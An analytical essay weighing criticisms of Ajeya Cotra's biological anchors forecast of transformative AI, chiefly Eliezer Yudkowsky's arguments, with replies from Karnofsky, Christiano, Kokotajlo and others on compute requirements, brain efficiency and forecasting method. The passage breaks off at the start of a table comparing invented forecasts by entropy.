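# The short-timeline critique of biological anchors: why some rationalists called the forecast too conservative

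## The biological anchors forecast and its critics

Biological anchors is a method of forecasting when very powerful AI will arrive. The forecaster takes the amount of computation that a human brain performs, or that evolution went through in producing one, as a guess at the computation needed to train such an AI, then estimates the year in which somebody could afford that much. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, developed the method in a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She estimated a 50% chance that such AI would arrive by about 2050. Several writers in the same circles thought this far too late. The best known of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also thought the method could not produce a meaningful date.

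The forecast concerns the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra specifies this as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, from about 3% a year to about 30%. If someone had trained a transformative model in 2020, the economy would have doubled by about 2024. Her critics more often speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as humans across most mental work. The two concepts are similar, but one could arrive before the other. A system that automated only scientific research might transform the economy without matching people at everything else, and an AGI might exist for some time before its effects appeared in growth statistics.

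### How the calculation works

Cotra counts computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. AlphaStar, the StarCraft-playing system that DeepMind trained in 2019, took about 10²³ of them. Her guesses at what TAI would need run up to 10⁴¹, so she reasons mostly in orders of magnitude, that is, in factors of ten. The forecast has four inputs:

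- the 2020 requirement: the FLOP it would take to train a transformative model using the architectures and algorithms of 2020
- algorithmic progress: how fast better methods bring that requirement down
- the price of computation, in FLOP per dollar
- spending: how many dollars go into the largest single training run

The largest project's spending in a given year, multiplied by FLOP per dollar, gives the computation it can buy. Algorithmic progress can be counted either as a fall in the computation required or as a multiplier on the computation bought. The second approach measures effective compute. If better algorithms halve the FLOP needed for a fixed level of performance, the same hardware supplies twice as much effective compute.

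Nobody knows the requirement, so Cotra spreads her probability over several guesses. The chance that TAI is affordable by year *t* is then a weighted sum:

P(t) = Σ wᵢ × Pr[ Rᵢ ≤ S(t) × Q(t) × Aᵢ(t) ]

Here wᵢ is the weight on guess *i*, and Rᵢ is the requirement under that guess, which is a probability distribution spanning many orders of magnitude. S is spending, Q is FLOP per dollar, and Aᵢ is the gain from better algorithms since 2020. The sum estimates when the computation becomes affordable. Concluding that TAI arrives at about that time requires a further judgement.

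### The anchors

An anchor is a biological quantity used as a guess at the requirement. Cotra has six, and the table gives the medians and weights from her report. Secondary accounts differ from it. For example, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, lists five anchors and gives 10⁴⁵ FLOP for evolution.

| Anchor | Basis of the guess | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
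|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human brain from birth to about age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A roughly brain-sized network trained on tasks of about 30 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-level computation, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A roughly brain-sized network trained on tasks of about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
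| Neural network, long horizon | A roughly brain-sized network trained on tasks of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

The three neural-network anchors carry 65% of the weight. They borrow only the size of the model from biology and take the amount of training from machine learning. Cotra's central estimate is that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and she supposes that a transformative model would need ten times that for each "subjective second", the stretch of processing that corresponds to a second of human thought. From the usual ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks (parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets), she infers about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.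 The training requirement follows from

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is FLOP per subjective second, P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples that a model of that size needs. H is the effective horizon length: the amount of experience it takes, on average, to tell whether one version of the model does better than a slightly different one. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost at once, while running a company might give it after years.

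Cotra applied the formula to a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. With 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, three billion parameters, a horizon of one hour, K of 1,700 and α of 0.8, the formula gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost some $200 million at 2020 prices. She cited this cost to explain why nobody had yet built such a model.

She called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought any value from a second to several years was plausible. The case for a long horizon begins with how slowly neural networks learn. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read, yet it was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language. A model that transforms the economy would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as humans do. Humans evolved that ability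 over generations that each lasted months or years, so training may have to test for it over similar periods.

Cotra listed several ways around this problem. A model can imitate human experts, or receive rewards from people who can already judge which steps will pay off later. It can string together short pieces of reasoning, and skills learnt on short tasks may carry over to longer ones. Several researchers told her they found it plausible that learning to predict what comes next would account for most of the training compute. She judged the medium horizon the most likely single hypothesis, but said the weights depended on intuitions that would differ from person to person. The weights matter a good deal because the short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart.

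The lifetime anchor gives the lowest compute estimate. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds performs 10²⁴ FLOP, only ten times what AlphaStar used. Cotra raised the median by three orders of magnitude, to 10²⁷, because existing models already needed far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, babies may be born with useful expectations about faces or physical objects, and human-made artefacts tend to cost several orders of magnitude more to manufacture than their natural counterparts. She called this adjustment somewhat arbitrary.

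She then adjusted for the amount of computation that was already affordable. She reasoned that if AlphaStar's computation or a little more were enough, some company would surely have trained a transformative model by 2020, or at least have earned a great deal from one that fell just short. She therefore set the probability of any requirement below 10²³ FLOP to roughly zero, left the probabilities above 10²⁷ unchanged, and scaled those in between. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one, and raised the lifetime median to 10²⁸. The argument is sensible, but this kind of adjustment can only move the forecast later.

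For the genome anchor, Cotra kept brain-level computation and a horizon of years but cut the parameters to 750 million, the number of bytes in the human genome. The rationale is that evolution searched through compact genomes that grew into large brains, and researchers might do something similar. Cotra doubted that anyone could design such an architecture soon. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, and if genome size determined the parameters needed, training a model to learn video games as people do would have cost only a few million dollars. Various attempts to build such a model had failed.

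The evolution anchor multiplies the time animals have had neurons, around 10¹⁶ seconds, by a rough estimate of the computation all their nervous systems performed per second. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second. With about 10²¹ such creatures alive at any time, that makes 10²⁵ FLOP per second and 10⁴¹ FLOP in total. She gave a 90% chance that this much computation or less would suffice. She estimated that AlphaStar had used less computation than evolution performed in one second, yet it could do far more than the earliest animals with nerves. Evolution was also wasteful, with populations much larger than an efficient search would need. The anchor is therefore a soft upper bound, and the true value is probably lower.

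### From computation to a date

Of the other three inputs, Cotra put the least work into algorithmic progress, as she acknowledges in the draft. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for TAI, because researchers cannot directly optimise for a task that no model yet performs. The resulting rate is about 30% a year, according to Astral Codex Ten. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

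Rough arithmetic shows when the compute a project could afford would match the compute it needs. By 2045, after ten halvings in the price of computation, a dollar buys 10²⁰ FLOP, up from 10¹⁷ in 2020. One per cent of US GDP, growing at 3% a year, comes to a little over $400 billion, which buys about 4 × 10³¹ FLOP. Efficiency gains of 30% a year over those 25 years multiply that by roughly 700, giving 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP of effective compute, the median of the medium-horizon anchor. The same calculation reaches the short-horizon median around 2035 and the long-horizon median around 2060. Cotra's full model, which uses wide distributions and a separate rate of algorithmic progress for each anchor, has its midpoint a few years after 2045.

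Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports the forecast as a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. About half of the remaining 20% or so comes from Cotra's assumption that TAI will not arrive this century if it requires more compute than the evolution anchor. Her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) rounds the original result to about 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050, which was also roughly her all-things-considered view in 2020.

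Cotra also published conservative and aggressive sets of inputs, which show how much the forecast varies around her best guess. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the median is 2090 under the conservative settings and 2040 under the aggressive ones. The chance of TAI by 2036 is 2% under the conservative settings, 18% under the best guess, and 45% under the aggressive settings. The report therefore allowed for early dates, but even its most aggressive version had a median twenty years away. When she released the work in *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" and asked readers not to circulate the charts on their own.

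### Who the parties are

Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, funded research on AI risk among many other causes, so it had a practical reason to want to know how much time remained. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving (2025) on November 18, 2025. The report grew out of discussions with two of the organisation's technical advisors, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, but it was Cotra's own work and did not represent the organisation's official view. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, still relied heavily on it. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers on his blog Cold Takes, he called it the forecast he found most informative.

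Cotra posted the draft in September 2020 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI whose regulars are often called rationalists. Yudkowsky founded the forum and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of advanced AI since long before the subject was popular. His reply to Cotra, "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works", appeared in December 2021. He seldom puts numbers on his expectations, but Astral Codex Ten notes that he once gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, "albeit not totally seriously". Daniel Kokotajlo, another LessWrong regular, kept Cotra's model but argued for different inputs. He later worked at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In 2026 the group moved his median forecast for an AI that could replace all of a leading company's software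 engineers from late 2029 to mid 2028.

Cotra and her critics had read each other's work for years and mostly agreed that AI might be extremely dangerous. None of the critics argued that machines would never think.

### A worthless method or a late answer

A critic of the forecast might be making either of two different claims, which are easy to confuse. One is that the method is worthless, because nobody can predict when AGI will come from how much computation a brain or evolution used. The other is that the forecast puts AGI too late. Yudkowsky makes both claims, while Kokotajlo makes only the second.

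If the method is worthless, Cotra's median of 2050 is not evidence for any date, including an earlier one such as 2030. Someone who had relied on the report would have to fall back on whatever else they knew. With nothing else to go on, they should probably spread their probability more widely, towards both the next decade and the next century.

Critics who say the forecast date is too late are claiming that it errs in a direction a careful reader could have predicted in advance, and this claim needs its own argument. Kokotajlo works inside the model, arguing that some input is wrong in a known direction. Yudkowsky argues that the model omits something that could only bring the date forward, because researchers will find methods that Cotra's framework does not account for.

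A critic can consistently believe that the evolution anchor carries no information about the date and that the date will be early, but the first belief doesn't support the second, so the early date needs a separate argument. Arguing "before 2050, because the evolution anchor is an overestimate" even sits uneasily with the first belief, because it treats the anchor as informative about the date, if only as a ceiling.

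Different evidence would also support the two complaints. If someone measures the inputs again, puts them into Cotra's equations and gets 2030, her answer was wrong but her method looks rather good. Alexander concluded roughly this in his retrospective. If AGI comes from a discovery that has little to do with the growth of computation, her method will have failed, even if the discovery happens in 2052.

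## Yudkowsky's first claim: brain comparisons cannot date AGI

Yudkowsky wrote *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) as an imaginary dialogue. He argues first with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 expected strong AI around 2010, then with later forecasters who used similar methods, and finally with a character called OpenPhil. He invented most of their lines. He objects that they all carefully measured some biological quantity that does not determine when AGI arrives.

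### What the date depends on

According to Yudkowsky, the date depends on three things:

- how much computation is available, which has grown steadily enough to graph
- how much people know about cognition and algorithms, which also grows, though nobody has a good way to measure it
- how much computation it takes to build AGI at each level of knowledge, about which we know almost nothing

Write C(t) for the computation available in year *t*, K(t) for the state of knowledge, and R(K) for the computation that somebody with that knowledge would need. AGI becomes possible in the first year when

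C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

C rises over time. K rises too, since researchers rarely lose a technique once they have it, and R falls as K rises. C should therefore meet R at some point, which makes Yudkowsky confident that AGI will come eventually. But a forecaster needs all three functions to work out the year, and can't do so if either K or R is unknown.

He illustrates this with a joke he calls Moore's Law of Mad Science, which says that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. If the law were exactly true, and someone estimated that destroying the world currently takes an IQ of 200 while the smartest people alive have 190, they would conclude that someone will be able to destroy the world in fifteen years. That date would be worthless despite the reliable trend and correct arithmetic, because nobody had any way to determine the current threshold.

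Cotra's model has a term for each of the three factors. Her anchors estimate R given 2020 knowledge, and she then assumes it falls at a steady rate. Yudkowsky thinks the anchors provide almost no information about R, because evolution built brains by methods very unlike an engineer's. He also doubts that a steady rate can represent the growth of knowledge, since he doesn't believe 2006 methods could have played Go at a professional level with only 16 times AlphaGo's computation.

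Moravec's character reasonably replies that his estimate might be wrong by three orders of magnitude, but that this is only ten years of hardware progress. Because hardware improves exponentially, a huge error in the requirement becomes a modest error in the date. Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon medians differ greatly, but they correspond to dates only about 25 years apart. So a forecaster can be very uncertain about the requirement and still say something useful about the date, if the uncertainty is bounded.

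Yudkowsky answers that biology doesn't supply those limits. He recalls the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar competition to predict how people would rate films. The winning entry in 2007 averaged the outputs of 107 separate models. The team didn't train one much larger model instead because there was then no standard way to get better results by putting far more computation into a model. If that was also true of general intelligence, R was for practical purposes infinite given what was known in 2007, whatever the brain's operation count. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether computation can produce the result at all, as well as how much it would take.

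In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman defended the emphasis on computation. Computation has grown by many orders of magnitude and the human labour applied to AI by only a few, and he thinks hardware accounts for more of the progress, partly because it lets researchers run more experiments. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, replied that a constant number of researchers still produces new algorithms every year, so knowledge can grow even when labour doesn't. Shulman's argument helps estimate how fast AI improves, but not how far it still has to go.

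Evidence since then counts somewhat against Yudkowsky on K. Astral Codex Ten finds that the gains from better methods since 2020 can be measured as multiples of computation, which makes the growth of knowledge look easier to graph than he expected. But R at the level of AGI is still a guess.

### The 20-watt argument

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Engineers have been able to supply a computer with that much power for decades, and nobody uses that milestone to date AGI. Yudkowsky points out that dating AGI by the brain's computation relies on the same kind of inference. If matching the brain's use of a resource were generally a good guide to the date, power would work as well as computation.

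Brains and computers use power in very different ways, since neurons use it to pump ions across membranes and chips use it to switch transistors. Yudkowsky argues that they will use computation in very different ways too. We find the power comparison silly because we know how both kinds of machine consume power. We know much less about how a brain uses its operations, and nothing about how the first AGI will use them, so the computation comparison seems more reasonable than it is. As he puts it, "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". He expects that someone who learnt the details of both would find the computation comparison equally futile.

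Karnofsky took this up in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He said he would be interested in a forecast based on power if the world were such that:

- we could separate the power that does useful computing from the power that a machine merely wastes
- AI performance improved systematically as this useful power increased
- AI systems were just coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's consumption
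- they were also just starting to succeed at tasks like vision and speech recognition, which probably mattered in evolution
- they had begun to show insect-like abilities at around an insect's level of power
- no better measure was available

He thinks computation is the better measure because extra power mainly serves to perform more computation. He also sees more reason to expect scientists to match the brain's efficiency in using computation, which depends on software, than its efficiency in using power, which depends on hardware.

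I think this reply succeeds against the 20-watt argument as Yudkowsky states it. The argument shows that a match in resources can't date anything by itself, but Karnofsky also cites evidence that performance rises with computation and that abilities have appeared at roughly the expected scale.

The value of the addition depends on the evidence about scale, which is imprecise. Better performance from more computation shows that scaling helps, but only the comparison with animals indicates how much computation human ability might require. Yudkowsky had used the same test against Moravec, arguing that if Moravec's theory were right, the supercomputers of 1988 should have been better at matching the agility and vision of spiders. By 2021 Karnofsky thought AI was passing a version of this test. But "insect-like" leaves a lot of room for judgement, and a forecaster could easily be off by several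 orders of magnitude.

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, thought Karnofsky had missed a more general point. Evolution and human research take different paths through the space of possible designs, so anyone who uses one path to predict the other has to show that they are connected. Jacob Cannell, who writes on LessWrong about brains and AI, answered that the two are clearly connected, because researchers know about the brain and deep learning partly reverse-engineers it. His answer seems right, but while it gives some support to the anchors that base a neural network's size on the brain's, it gives much less to the anchor that counts all of evolution's computation.

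### Does the brain waste computation?

Yudkowsky is confident that a sufficiently skilled designer could build a mind as powerful as a human one using fewer operations per second than a brain usefully performs. One reason is that neurons are slow. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so anything a brain does at the speed of perception takes no more than about 100 steps in sequence. Brains compensate by doing an enormous number of things in parallel. A fast serial processor can imitate many slow parallel ones, but the reverse is not generally true, so some tasks that take a brain a huge number of operations should take a chip far fewer. Another reason is that neurons are noisy, and exact arithmetic requires many noisy parts.

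He also argues that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. Evolution has brought ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, close to perfect efficiency, but that enzyme is over 1.5 billion years old. General intelligence is very recent, so he thinks it would be bizarre if evolution had already perfected its software.

Cannell disputed the physics. The limit in question is Landauer's, the least heat a machine must release when it erases one bit, about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature. Cannell argued that cells use about one molecule of ATP per bit to copy DNA, which he estimated was within an order of magnitude of the limit. He added that the usual figure is too low, because it applies only to a bit that comes out wrong half the time or to a computation that takes forever.

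The DNA claim depends on that second point. *The astonishing efficiency of life* (2017), by Christopher Kempes and colleagues, reports that DNA replication is about 165 times worse than Landauer's bound. Cannell's allowance for reliability raises the minimum energy about fiftyfold, which would reduce the gap to a factor of about three.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, argues that physics does not impose the higher floor, because a machine can in principle recover most of the energy that represents a bit when it erases the bit. Cannell had also estimated that the analog equivalent of multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes about 6,000 electronvolts. The reply puts the minimum for a digital multiplication below 0.32 electronvolts. Cannell then clarified that he meant the limits of "conventional computation", meaning machines that people currently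 know how to build.

Two physicists whom Open Philanthropy consulted were closer to Yudkowsky's view. Jess Riedel, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit. David Wolpert, who co-wrote the DNA work, said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020) that he expected the machinery that carries a signal along a neuron to be very far from that limit. Both were giving expert opinions rather than measurements. I suspect Yudkowsky is right about the ultimate limit, and Cannell could still be right about ordinary hardware.

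However, another commenter told Cannell that he was missing the point, because energy efficiency is different from computational efficiency. Energy efficiency is about how much energy each operation uses, and computational efficiency about how many operations a task takes. A wasteful program can run on energy-efficient chips. Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* lists software efficiency as a separate item and doesn't directly address it, and he later described his argument about software as "softer and less quantitative". But Yudkowsky had invited the confusion by offering a thermodynamic figure as evidence that brains waste computation. His argument about serial processing is better, because it is at least about operations.

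The dispute matters little for dating AGI, though it attracted enough interest that somebody offered a *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. Even if no mind could match a human with fewer operations than a brain uses, we wouldn't know how much computation it would take to train a mind that did match one with the methods of 2035. If a thousandth of the operations were enough, we wouldn't know when anybody would find the design. Open Philanthropy's own report on the brain says that its methods are not direct guides to the minimum computation needed. They can show that a given amount would be enough with the right software, but that software "may be very hard to create", so a forecaster still needs K.

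### Several anchors and wide intervals

OpenPhil's character asks for some credit for using several anchors and wide distributions, and Yudkowsky refuses. He argues that the mad-science forecast would not become reliable if it used five estimates of the highest IQ on Earth and three of the IQ needed to destroy the world. A wide enough interval may contain the right answer by coincidence, but its centre still comes from the method he rejects. He thinks the extra calculations may even do harm, because readers give more authority to a long report full of them. In his view, so much uncertainty should have led Cotra to discard the model.

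*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 post that takes Yudkowsky's side, explains more clearly when averaging works. One can estimate the effect of malaria nets from population studies, or by multiplying net use by the cases each net prevents. Both methods estimate the same quantity, so averaging their results reduces the noise. Chains of rough guesses can also be surprisingly accurate. If each of five steps is off by a factor of two, the errors typically compound to a factor of about 4.6. But neither averaging nor chaining helps if one of the steps has no connection to the answer. The post treats the evolution anchor as a warning sign, since over 90% of the computation it counts occurred in nematodes, which seem to have little to do with how humans evolved.

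Alexander defends the forecast by arguing that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. The arithmetic is right, but I don't think it answers Yudkowsky. Five of the six anchors, which together carry 80% of the weight, start from the same estimate of how much computation a brain performs. If the first AGI uses computation so differently that this estimate is irrelevant, all five fail together, and averaging the anchors won't reveal the error.

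The wide distributions are still useful to readers who conclude from them that the requirement could lie almost anywhere across eighteen orders of magnitude, which is roughly right. But the forecast misleads readers who remember only the median.

### Compared with what?

Instead of using the model, Yudkowsky recommends expecting no good information about timing until AGI is close. He says people should plan on at most two years' warning, and perhaps less if they aren't watching closely. His evidence is that two years before the first aeroplane and the first nuclear weapon, some people thought each was fifty years off, while others had announced them as imminent decades too early. He allows that somebody with rare insight into where research is heading might do better, but he would expect that person to make bold and correct predictions about nearer events too.

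Christiano objected that anyone who says a forecasting method doesn't work should compare it with another method. Without a comparison, he thought, the methodological points might be sound but the title was "mostly misleading clickbait". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agreed that Yudkowsky hadn't fully set out an alternative but thought the demand unreasonable. The good forecasters he had spoken to used complicated methods they found hard to explain, and he had often learnt from people who could say that a method was broken but couldn't fully describe what they did instead. Christiano accepted that a critic needn't spell out the better method, but argued that "never works" is a claim about the past that is hard to support without saying what would have worked better.

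I think they are both right, but about different parts of the dialogue. One can see what is wrong with the mad-science forecast without having a rival forecast, and the three-factor argument works in the same way. But "never works" is a claim about a track record, which reasoning about R and K cannot establish.

The two-year rule has the same weakness. Yudkowsky supports it with a couple of famous inventions, without counting how often longer forecasts succeeded. It also doesn't follow from the three-factor argument, which implies that we don't know the date but has no bearing on how much warning we will get.

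People also have to make plans in the meantime, and Kokotajlo pointed out that a probability distribution over dates matters when advising somebody on whether to go to graduate school. Yudkowsky concedes that anyone who plans is acting as if they had such probabilities, and he asks only that they admit the numbers are intuitive and probably not very good. So he needs a distribution as much as Cotra does, but he says her calculation should have no influence on it. The three-factor argument justifies giving the calculation little weight, but giving it none would require the brain to be no guide to R, and Karnofsky's evidence makes that hard to believe.

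## Yudkowsky's second claim: the forecast falls too late

Yudkowsky also thinks that Cotra's date is too late, and that a careful forecaster could have known this in 2020. This is a more serious charge than an ordinary mistake, because if her median was predictably late, she should have moved it earlier before publishing, until she could no longer tell whether it was too early or too late.

### Why the error would have a direction

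Yudkowsky starts with evolution. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a character from about 2006 estimates that evolving the human brain took 10⁴³ operations and concludes that AGI is a long way off. Yudkowsky remembers dismissing a figure of this kind at the time as absurdly high. The OpenPhil character asks whether he had foreseen that researchers would use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors and needs much less computation than evolution's trial and error. Yudkowsky hadn't foreseen this. He had only noticed that people would rerun evolution if they had no idea how to design a mind, and he expected them to get some idea.

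Naming the method in advance would have required knowing an important truth that only a few people know yet, which Yudkowsky calls a Thielian secret, after the investor Peter Thiel. Predicting that some more efficient method would turn up was much easier, because "knowledge is a ratchet that usually only turns one way".

He thinks the same reasoning applies to Cotra. Her neural-network anchors estimate the compute needed for one route to AGI, training a roughly brain-sized network by gradient descent. Perhaps nobody knew a more efficient route in 2020, but three decades is long enough for an intensively researched field to change its methods more than once. Researchers will also be looking for more efficient routes, and Cotra's own assumptions give them a strong motive, since they imply that the largest training run will cost hundreds of billions of dollars by the 2040s.

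Yudkowsky mentions mixture-of-experts as an example of what a route that needs less computation might look like. In this technique, engineers train smaller networks to handle different parts of a task and then combine them. He didn't expect it to succeed. If he had, he wouldn't have mentioned it, because he didn't want to help anyone build AGI sooner.

The OpenPhil character replies that the model already allows for more efficient methods, since it assumes that the computation needed for a fixed task halves every two or three years. Yudkowsky answers that AGI's builders will take a different route that uses computation in a different way, rather than follow Cotra's route with less computation. But Cotra's assumption could still give roughly the right date if it matched the average reduction in computation from new routes. To show that the forecast is too late, Yudkowsky needs to show that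 the average reduction will be larger than Cotra assumed, and the ratchet only shows that there will be some reduction.

He also argues that the model fails no matter when AGI arrives. If it comes in 2025, researchers may build it with methods that some of them already know, and the forecast was far too late. If it comes in 2040, they will have found a route that Cotra didn't model. However, both examples fall before 2050, and he doesn't consider a case in which AGI needs a new idea that nobody has until 2070. Cotra would have modeled the wrong route in that case too, but her date would have been too early. Yudkowsky admits that he knows much less about when the next big change of method will come than about whether one will.

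### A scale between two anchors

For readers who insist on using biology, Yudkowsky suggests a scale between two anchors. The upper anchor is the computation that evolution used to invent brains, and the lower anchor is the computation needed to run one brain. The more people know about building minds, the closer they can get to the lower anchor.

Yudkowsky supposes that in 1960, researchers with an unlimited computer might have had no quicker way to AGI than a vast evolutionary tournament between programs, requiring 10⁴³ operations. He estimates that gradient descent has since reduced the computation needed by about ten orders of magnitude, bringing it closer to that of a single brain, and he expects later discoveries to reduce it further. If so, Cotra's forecast is too late because it treats the current requirement as more permanent than it is.

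The compute needed to run a brain depends on how long it runs. If Cotra's 10²⁴ FLOP for a human lifetime is the low end of the scale, the scale covers 19 orders of magnitude, and gradient descent, at 10³³, is about halfway along it.

Kokotajlo objected in the comments that the biological anchors framework already does this. It puts nearly all the probability between the lifetime anchor and the evolution anchor, and its allowance for algorithmic progress shifts that probability towards lower compute requirements every year. He agreed with Yudkowsky, however, that the shift was too slow. He thought ordinary improvements probably come more slowly than Cotra's rate, but that occasional breakthroughs raise the average above it. He also thought the date would be hard to predict because it depends so much on when the breakthroughs happen.

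Yudkowsky's own numbers don't imply a much faster average rate than Cotra's. Ten orders of magnitude between 1960 and 2021 means the cost halved about every 1.8 years, compared with about every 2.6 years at Cotra's rate of 30% a year. Over the 25 years from 2020, the faster rate would multiply effective compute by an extra factor of about 18. This brings the date forward by only about four years in the rough calculation that reaches the medium-horizon median in 2045.

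This is a crude calculation, and Yudkowsky warns against eyeballing the scale to get a date. He calls the scale "nothing but a clever argument" for persuading people who make mistakes that he can't fully correct. He prefers to imagine a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995, so he doesn't regard one brain as the minimum. But without the dates and distances, the scale shows only that the computation needed to build AI falls over time, which Cotra had already assumed.

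### Can a worthless estimate be too high?

The OpenPhil character then makes the best objection in the dialogue, asking Yudkowsky to choose between two of his claims. He has called Cotra's estimate predictably too high, but he has also denied that her calculation gives even a soft upper bound on the computation AGI needs. He doubts that the system she imagines would work at all, and mostly suspects that the exact GPT architecture, enlarged to the size she calculates for a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3.

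Calling an estimate a soft upper bound is almost the same as calling it a predictable overestimate, and Open Philanthropy's own defence depends on reading the anchors as soft bounds. If her route would work with roughly the compute she estimates, new methods should reduce the requirement, so her estimate is both a soft upper bound and a predictable overestimate. If her route wouldn't work, the true requirement could be far higher than she thinks, and nobody can say in advance that she has overestimated it.

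The ratchet can't solve this problem for Yudkowsky, because it means the compute requirement is falling but doesn't establish the starting level. Suppose that building AGI with 2020 methods would have taken 10⁴⁰ FLOP, rather than Cotra's medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴. Better methods would then have to cut the requirement by five and a half orders of magnitude more than she assumes just to match her date. If no amount of computation would have been enough in 2020, the date of AGI depends on when somebody has the missing idea.

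The OpenPhil character tests this claim against Moravec's forecast by asking why Yudkowsky wouldn't have told Moravec in 1988 that engineers were bound to find a more efficient way than biology, so AGI would arrive before 2010. That prediction would have been wrong. Yudkowsky gives the point some weight and admits that he used to talk like this himself. He once had a T-shirt spray-painted with "Singularity 2005". He now thinks the right response to Moravec's estimate was "I don't know".

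Yudkowsky still believes that Moravec overestimated the minimum computation needed for a human-level mind. This is consistent, since Moravec's figure could be far more than a mind needs in principle and still far less than anyone in 2010 would have needed in practice. But the same could be true of Cotra's figures. Even if a perfect designer could build AGI with less computation than she estimates, the designers of 2050 might not be able to.

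Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice" in the objection. He now says that the biological estimate, taken on its own terms, is very weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. Separately, his own model of AI gives earlier dates than Cotra's.

The concession means that Yudkowsky, unlike Kokotajlo, can't start from Cotra's anchors and argue that faster progress brings the date forward. His case for an earlier date depends on his own model, so readers need to know what is in it.

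### The model he doesn't disclose

Yudkowsky says his behaviour seems to reveal a distribution "whose median seems to fall well before 2050", but he has deliberately not tried to work out a year. He fears that probabilities he put into words would be worse than his intuitions, and that discussing dates is bad for people's mental health, including his own. He doesn't list the inputs to his model or explain how they produce a date.

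Yudkowsky thinks that if a method as inefficient as gradient descent is enough for AGI, AGI will probably arrive before 2040, though he puts three question marks after the year. He also moves his dates somewhat later than his first guess because he has noticed that events take longer than he expects.

Yudkowsky has made a loose prediction, but readers can't check the reasoning behind it. They can change Cotra's inputs and see how her date changes, but they can only decide how far to trust Yudkowsky's judgement. He asks Cotra to back her very wide published distribution with bold predictions about nearer events. It is also fair to ask this of him, since he thinks her distribution is centred in the wrong place.

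Opinion has since moved closer to Yudkowsky's view. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective says that a forecast centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible" and that the debate is now mostly over dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s. This shift supports his claim that the forecast fell too late, though the arrival of AGI would be stronger evidence. It gives less support to his reasons. The retrospective credits Cotra with correctly anticipating how much AI would gain from scale, while Yudkowsky doubted that scaling up GPT would lead much further. But he was talking about an unmodified architecture, and later systems include other improvements, so their success doesn't settle whether he was wrong.

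### Does doubt favour later dates?

Near the end of the dialogue, a character called Chris Humbali argues that Yudkowsky should move his forecast later simply because he might be wrong. Yudkowsky says Open Philanthropy has never argued this way. He included the argument because somebody he had met seemed puzzled, and even offended, that he wasn't moving his estimates towards the organisation's.

Humbali reasons that a forecast with an early median packs more probability into each of the next few years, so it has lower entropy than Cotra's, meaning it is less spread out. He thinks someone who might be mistaken should be less confident and spread their probability more widely, and he concludes that this must push the median later.

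For a list of possible outcomes with probabilities pᵢ, entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A forecast that puts all its probability on one outcome has an entropy of zero. An equal split between two outcomes gives one bit, and an equal split among four gives two bits. The table applies the formula to three invented forecasts, which for simplicity all place the arrival of AGI between 2020 and 2059.

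| Forecast | 2020s | 2030s | 2040s | 2050s | Median | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
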